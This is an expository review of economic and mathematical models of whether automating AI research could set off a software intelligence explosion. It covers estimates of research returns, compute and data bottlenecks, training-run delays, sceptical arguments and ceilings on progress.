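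The values that Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, give a rough illustration. They put r at about 0.83. A thousandfold jump in effort would make progress about 15 times as fast, after which each doubling would take 6% longer than the last. Twelve doublings would take about five months instead of four and a half years. In practice, the speedup would be smaller, because automation would arrive gradually and experiments would need chips too. But it would fade slowly, and people might not be able to tell it from an explosion in the first few months.

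### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing steadily, because E^λ and A^β must then be rising at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues use this method in their calibration, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1.

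In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case for higher values of r. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

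Dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of r if growth hasn't been steady. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record its playing strength after each batch of improvements. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model that used the whole history gave 0.83, which still isn't significantly below 1.

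For most other fields, researchers have only one average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian methods to combine each rate with yearly counts of researchers and loose initial assumptions about λ and β, which gave a range of plausible values. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same approach to three fields of AI.

| Estimate by | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
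| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
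| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. The rows are also not fully independent, since Ho worked on both of the first two sets of estimates, which share a method and some data. The highest value, for SAT solvers, is based on some of the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the doubling time, so they inferred two years from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, whose performance was assumed to double every two years.

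### Authors as a substitute for researchers

Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, they used papers tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Someone who helped with a single paper counts as an author, but an engineer who trains models at a company all year without publishing doesn't.

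Undercounting researchers by a constant proportion would not affect the estimate of r, which depends only on growth, but the estimate is skewed if the missing researchers grow in number at a different rate from those counted. Suppose efficiency has doubled six times. Then r is about 1.2 if the number of authors in a narrowly defined field has doubled five times, but 2 if a broader count has doubled only three times. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts of a young field often grow much faster because they start from so few people.

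No tag picks out exactly the right researchers to count, because ideas cross between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and came largely from computer vision. Counting every vision researcher would include a lot of irrelevant work, but counting none would leave out people who improved language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on staff and computing at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing spending about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. This puts r at about 0.96, half the value they got for language models by counting papers. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also benefits from. Academic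 staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

Counts of people or papers may not even help predict progress. In the US productivity data, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that measured research effort had no effect. They could reject it in chess, but there they measured effort by the number of tests run, and running a test is mostly computing.

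### Better ideas or more computing

The strongest reason to think the estimates are too high is that AI companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years as their staff. If researchers found better algorithms partly because more chips let them run more and larger experiments, an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and computing combine, the effective value of r falls by about two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1.

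Some advances also depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. With research inputs tripling each year, those rates imply an r of about 0.4 for small models and 0.8 for the largest.

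However, most estimates cover only pre-training, which makes r too low. They leave out gains from later training, such as teaching models to reason, and from the software that lets models use tools. A 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which covers all these stages, puts the improvement at tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, r would be about 2.1. Leaving out computing makes r too high, and nobody has good enough data to say which error is larger.

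Tadepalli tried to measure how efficiently finished models run, the kind of efficiency that matters most for an automated workforce. The main evidence was the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test with openly available models, after allowing for better hardware. This evidence alone implied that efficiency had risen about 3.2-fold a year. Because it covered few models and a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the figure to 2.5-fold. Research staff had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and comparing the two growth rates gives the r of 1.07.

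This estimate still uses simple division, the method that overestimated r threefold in chess, and counts only people as research input. Even without those problems, the uncertainty would be wide. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and the conditions for a software intelligence explosion held in 49% of them, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The conditions held in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

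### More researchers or better ones

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If so, running more copies of a mediocre AI system may achieve little, while making the system smarter could help much more than the model implies, so estimates of r could be too low.

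Tadepalli's own model separates the two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets developers run more AI researchers, while greater capability increases the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans must still do eventually limit progress. Improving only capability spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more work. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency improved more slowly than capability relative to the rate each needed, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. However, the model still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within each task, so Tadepalli's objection applies to it too, though less strongly.

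The Jones model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress immediately. In reality, both human and AI researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the model where growth was a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort many times within a year.

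### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already got most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose three kinds of experiment:

1. Measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Studies of published papers can't separate the two because researchers usually change both at once. If data account for most of the gains, an explosion driven by new algorithms becomes less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data.
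2. Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.
3. Test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make most of their discoveries cheaply.

The third experiment is the hardest to do outside the leading companies, because testing an idea at the largest scale takes enough computing power to train a leading model. Assigning budgets at random would also be difficult, since a company would have to hold back computing power from some of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems instead of people in such trials. An even easier option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers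 would only be informed guesses, but the managers have seen what happened when their own teams and budgets grew.

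## What could weaken or stop the feedback loop

The Jones model has a single input, research effort, but AI research also needs chips and data, and it includes tasks that AI systems still do badly. Any of these could become a bottleneck, in which case adding more AI researchers may achieve little, even if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1. How much a bottleneck matters depends on whether researchers can work around it.

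### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers would still share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. If they could cope by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, labour and compute would be substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, the two are complements, and millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

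Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula for research effort F, with equal weight on compute K and labour L, is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the table, K and L both start at 1, and only labour increases.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
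|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending, so a share of one-third would require an r above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. But with σ at 0.9, research effort could still rise about 500-fold before levelling off, which would feel like an explosion to people living through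 it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise relative to chip prices and companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58.

They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models, so they measured compute by how many experiments close to those models' scale it could run. This gave an estimated σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

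The two results differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout, which looks like substitution if compute was getting cheaper but like complementarity if experiments were getting more expensive.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of R&D compute. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would do little harm, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the error could badly distort the second result.

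The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale carried over reliably, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage like this wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but the compute constraint would keep loosening if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small runs already work, though nobody knows the method's limits.

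### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can be a poor guide to which ideas are best, because some of the most important ideas in AI have looked unimpressive in them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped individual parts of a small modern model for older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

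But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to the size of notable models in 2023 and estimated that an early version of the transformer was about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. The gains they could reconstruct came to 3,360-fold in total, and these two changes account for 88% of that, measured in doublings.

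That is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. But if the finding is roughly right, much of the progress that researchers attributed to better algorithms depended on bigger training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't expect the same gains.

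It also casts doubt on the growth rates used to estimate r. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. As training runs grow, the efficiency of the same series of models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest this may be because researchers were looking for algorithms that work well at those scales. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that make the best use of a fixed supply. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed hardware would search for those methods, as many university groups already do. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested how much such a search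 could find.

### Data from the real world

Language models initially learned mainly from internet text. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of that text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. Automated trial and error avoids the shortage in mathematics and programming, because it produces more data when given more computing power.

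Much of AI R&D suits this method, because an agent that rewrites training code can run it and measure whether the model learns faster. Biology is harder, because an agent designing a drug may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, and the results are noisy and expensive. AI could therefore improve much faster at AI R&D than at medicine.

Data could slow the core loop too, if most of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that it does. Some of those gains are hard to repeat, since filtering poor text out of a training set mostly helps the first time. Data for the later stages of training looks easier to expand, because AI systems can help design the exercises and the programs that check them. Other researchers cited by Cunningham and colleagues think data matters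 less, because better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the data they already have.

### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do everything except ten days of work that needs human judgement. If AI does its 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten times.

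| AI's speed on its share of the work | Total speed-up if people do 10% | Total speed-up if people do 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Instant | 10 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column shows why the cap isn't permanent. When AI takes over nine of the ten remaining days, the cap rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. If AI halved the human share every year, the cap would double every year. How fast the cap rises therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. That could be slow, because the tasks that remain longest are likely to be the hardest to automate.

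Economic history supports both halves of this argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all "weak links", so unlimited output of the others can't make up for a shortage of one. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at their historical pace on the tasks they already did.

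Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links are gone. These numbers are rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated. They also cover the whole economy, which includes much physical work. AI R&D is done mostly on computers, so its weak links could disappear sooner.

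Choosing what to work on may be one of the last research tasks that AI takes over. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the estimates of r, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation. Computers do it very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software, but failed badly at choosing hypotheses and at noticing when an approach wasn't working. Chan and colleagues, however, report that in some situations AI systems now predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. Both findings could be right, because picking the better of several ideas is easier than running a whole project.

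### Narrow accelerations and temporary spurts

The core loop only requires AI systems to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones don't.

For example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the one before but adds 30% less to broad capabilities. Efficiency would accelerate, but progress in broad capabilities would slow, because its rate would be multiplied by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, with every doubling. A shortage of real-world data could produce this pattern.

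Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI might solve old mathematical problems and advance computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow. The acceleration could also spread, because a system built to score well on narrow tests might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce.

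Even the narrow loop could end quickly if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also happen when a process is close to a natural limit. For example, if software already gets half of what a chip can deliver, it can improve only twofold.

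They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. This is a problem for the loop if Gundlach and colleagues are right that a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for 72% of past gains.

METR has measured something like a spurt on a small scale. Its staff had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement and kept finding more. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and a better model might start a new spurt where the last one ended. A succession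 of spurts could add up to sustained acceleration, just as a succession of S-curves can look exponential.

### The loop through chips and investment

The argument so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. In reality, better AI earns money that buys more chips, and AI can also help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher economic output also pays for more research and computing power, which creates a second feedback loop.

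The loops' strengths add up, so together they can cross the threshold even if none would alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the combined strength must exceed 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but if investment loops added 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough for growth to keep accelerating.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. This shows how little automation the model needs outside software, though the infinite output isn't a literal forecast. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that if AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as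 far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere.

These low thresholds depend on the model's σ of 1 between tasks, which rules out hard bottlenecks because plenty of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Speeding up 90% of the work a thousandfold would then increase output about 500-fold, compared with 9.9-fold in the research project above. Davidson and colleagues think real bottlenecks are important and would weaken the loops as AI labour became abundant, but they also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Their position is therefore closer to Jones and Tonetti's than their headline results suggest, since in both models the outcome depends on how fast automation reaches the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues add that if the loops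 are only just strong enough, growth could take many decades to explode.

The investment loop also runs more slowly than the software loop, because companies have to build factories and power supplies. It can run into political resistance too. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### The general sceptical case

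Some sceptics reject the idea of an intelligence explosion on broader grounds. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. According to a summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, his case relies mainly on diminishing returns. Drug and agricultural research have needed ever more money for the same progress, and even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck would be enough to stop an explosion, because a process can't run faster than its slowest part.

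It is fair to ask for evidence, since nobody has directly measured how strong the feedback loop is. The argument from diminishing returns is incomplete, because an advance in AI can create more researchers, while a discovery in drug research doesn't. A single bottleneck stops the loop only while the bottleneck lasts.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, described a different bottleneck in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as its brain, and that most human intelligence lies in the tools and knowledge of a whole civilisation, so a cleverer machine would still need a richer environment to learn from. He also argued that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources, because other parts of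 the system hold it back. But that growth in resources took decades, whereas full automation could multiply the AI research workforce a thousandfold within a few years. The need for a rich environment is also a weaker obstacle in AI R&D than in fields that depend on the physical world, because AI agents can create many of their own experiments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put most weight on slow real-world feedback and slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Self-driving cars took many years to develop partly because companies had to collect experience on real roads without endangering people. Their argument is strong against expecting the whole economy to accelerate as soon as AI research does,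 but weaker against a narrow acceleration inside AI companies, which are unusually quick to adopt their own tools and can test many improvements on their own computers.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against some dangers. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because someone who wants to do damage only has to break one link. An AI system superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else could still help an attacker hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

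## How long an explosion would take

Even if nothing breaks the feedback loop, each cycle takes time. Researchers, human or artificial, have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help them find the next one. The speed of an explosion depends as much on the length of this delay as on the size of the improvement.

The simplest illustration comes from Solomonoff's 1985 essay, as Ord retells it. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth takes three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computers in theory become infinitely fast after four years.

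Solomonoff's own equations also included the cost of the artificial researchers. If each year's spending would buy as much research capacity, at the starting price, as the whole human computer science community has, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from computing getting cheaper. Solomonoff considered the 11.11-year case realistic. He thought infinity was "a bit high", but expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

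### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Ord examined when curves like these reach infinity and when they only rise very fast. In the usual equation, dA/dt = kAᵖ, growth is faster than exponential whenever p is above 1, and A then reaches infinity on a definite date. In the Jones model with AI doing all the research, p equals 1 + λ − β, so A reaches infinity whenever r is above 1.

Other equations behave differently. Suppose A grows at a speed f(A) that depends on its current level. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the small rises gives the time for the whole climb:

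t = ∫ dA/f(A)

A reaches infinity on a finite date only if this total stays finite however high A climbs. If f(A) is A², A climbs from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If f(A) is A log A, the total grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units of time, whereas an exponential, with f(A) = A, would take 229. A reaches 10 to the power of a million after 14.6 units, but it is finite on every date.

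This equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from each other's work. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, and that ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of that range. The range becomes much wider once the model includes delays.

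### Growth in steps

The equations so far assume that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. Ord compares the real process to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to notice, but the equivalent steps in AI development can last months or years. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

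Suppose every generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level, so that Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ². Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 11 trillion in 18 months. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity in the first three months, but the stepwise version never does, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the gains are, as long as the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum.

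Infinity becomes possible again if generations keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that:

A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For A to grow without limit in a finite time, infinitely many generations must fit into that time, and their gains must have an infinite total. If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A has a ceiling. If both conditions hold, A passes every level by the date on which the series of generations ends.

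The first condition is demanding because generation times must approach zero and do so fast enough. The table shows how many years are needed if the first generation takes two years.

| Generations completed | Each takes half as long as the last | The nth takes 2/n years | Each takes half as long, but never less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
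| 100 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 253 |

Only the halving series has a finite total. In the third column, generation times also approach zero, but too slowly to keep the total from growing without limit. The last column matches the halving series for the first four generations, then progresses much more slowly.

World population is a real example of a quantity that could not follow its fitted curve to infinity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, a month before that date, the population was still finite, as it had to be, because people cannot have children at ever younger ages without limit.

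### What the theorem does not rule out

Ord gives two cases that show how little the gain per generation matters to the theorem. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This fails the condition on time, so A never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This meets both conditions, so A reaches infinity.

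The first case would be far more alarming to live through. Starting from 1, A would have 620 digits after about two years. In the second case, A would have risen by only about 10 after nine and a half years, and infinity would be about a century away. The theorem determines whether a curve has a vertical asymptote, but that is a poor guide to how dangerous its first few years would be.

Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Even without further acceleration, this would create many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

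Shrinking doubling times also don't show that A will become infinite. Doubling time depends on both how long a generation takes and how much A grows in it, so a two-second generation that quadruples A has the same doubling time as a one-second generation that doubles it. In the example with three-month generations, A's doubling time falls from three months to about four days within 18 months, purely because the gains grow. Ord adds that monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in that pattern forever without A becoming infinite.

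What happens instead depends on how short generations can get. In Ord's favoured scenario, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off near a ceiling. For example, if each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year. The minimum generation time, which can't be inferred from measurements of past returns, sets the top speed in this scenario, so Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

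### Training runs

Training a new model from scratch is probably the longest unavoidable delay in today's software loop. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much this would slow an explosion. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so this delay was getting longer while progress was fast.

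Epoch AI also expected the growth to stop, because a very long run ends up behind a shorter one that started later with better chips and algorithms. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best length for a run is 1/g years, where g is the continuous growth rate of hardware and software efficiency combined. Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold, which puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Companies would therefore have their own reason to shorten runs during an explosion.

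A company that doubles its training efficiency can either train a better model in the same time or train an equally good one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson used this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. His central guess was that efficiency must double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is proportionally larger when research speeds up after fewer doublings. If a single doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

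This result assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. In most versions, efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows the number of months until the equations reach infinity, which Davidson uses as a marker for the end of the explosion.

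| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long. Davidson concluded that the explosion would then be unlikely to finish within ten months. Finishing that quickly would be much more plausible if the first run took a month or less.

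The simulation lets training time shrink towards zero, an assumption Ord doubts. A minimum training time would matter most near the end, when the simulated runs become implausibly short. It would cause much less delay in the early months, when runs are still far longer than any such minimum, and those months matter most to anyone who has to react to an explosion.

Developers can also improve a model without training a new one, by giving it further training, writing better prompts, connecting it to better tools or making it cheaper to run. Forethought treats many of these improvements as available almost immediately. A company could repeat this shorter loop many times while its next large model is still training. But Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but its underlying model would stay the same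 and limit the gains. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either repeated improvement or more efficient training could go.

So the three-month training run is a weak reason to assume an explosion must be slow. It makes an explosion lasting weeks hard to believe if automation arrives suddenly, but it does little to rule out one lasting a year.

### How far progress could go

How much an explosion changes also depends on where it stops. Ord lists several possible limits, and growth would level off at the first one it reached. The highest is the limit of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Far below that, there may be a limit to what silicon chips can do, and another to what neural networks can do on those chips. Missing training data could hold back particular skills, especially those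 people find hard to put into words. An AI system could also stall early because it grew too complex to improve.

A software intelligence explosion has a lower ceiling than one that includes new hardware, because even perfect algorithms can get only so much out of a fixed stock of chips. But that ceiling could still be very high. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate both the speed and the size of such an explosion in 2025, assuming that AI had already fully automated AI R&D. Their model has three main inputs:

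- **The initial jump.** They assumed that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in the early 2020s.
- **The returns to research effort.** They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress slows down after the initial jump in some simulations and speeds up in others.
- **The distance to the ceiling.** They assumed that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion, which is about 20 to 53 doublings.

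They ran many simulations with different combinations of these values. Their overall guess was a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which includes gains from more and better chips, although in the model all the gains have to come from software.

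The initial jump in speed from automation can make an explosion fast even without further acceleration. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months before automation, as in the 17-month calculation, and automation makes progress eight times as fast. Each doubling then takes about 17 days. If r is exactly 1, progress stays at that speed, and 20 doublings take just over 11 months. The explosion would end then if the ceiling were at the low end of the range, or continue for another year and a half if it were at the high end.

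Every ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range is high enough for the nine doublings in the 17-month calculation, but most are too low for the 51 doublings needed with Tadepalli's lower estimate of r.

The distance to the ceiling is also the input with the least evidence. To estimate how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, Davidson asked various people what improvements might be possible and how large they could be, then had others review the estimates. He called them especially speculative and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. Critics argued that a wider range would give more weight to very large explosions. It would also include lower ceilings, but these could only cut an explosion short, while higher ceilings would allow progress that the original simulations excluded.

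## How strongly AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

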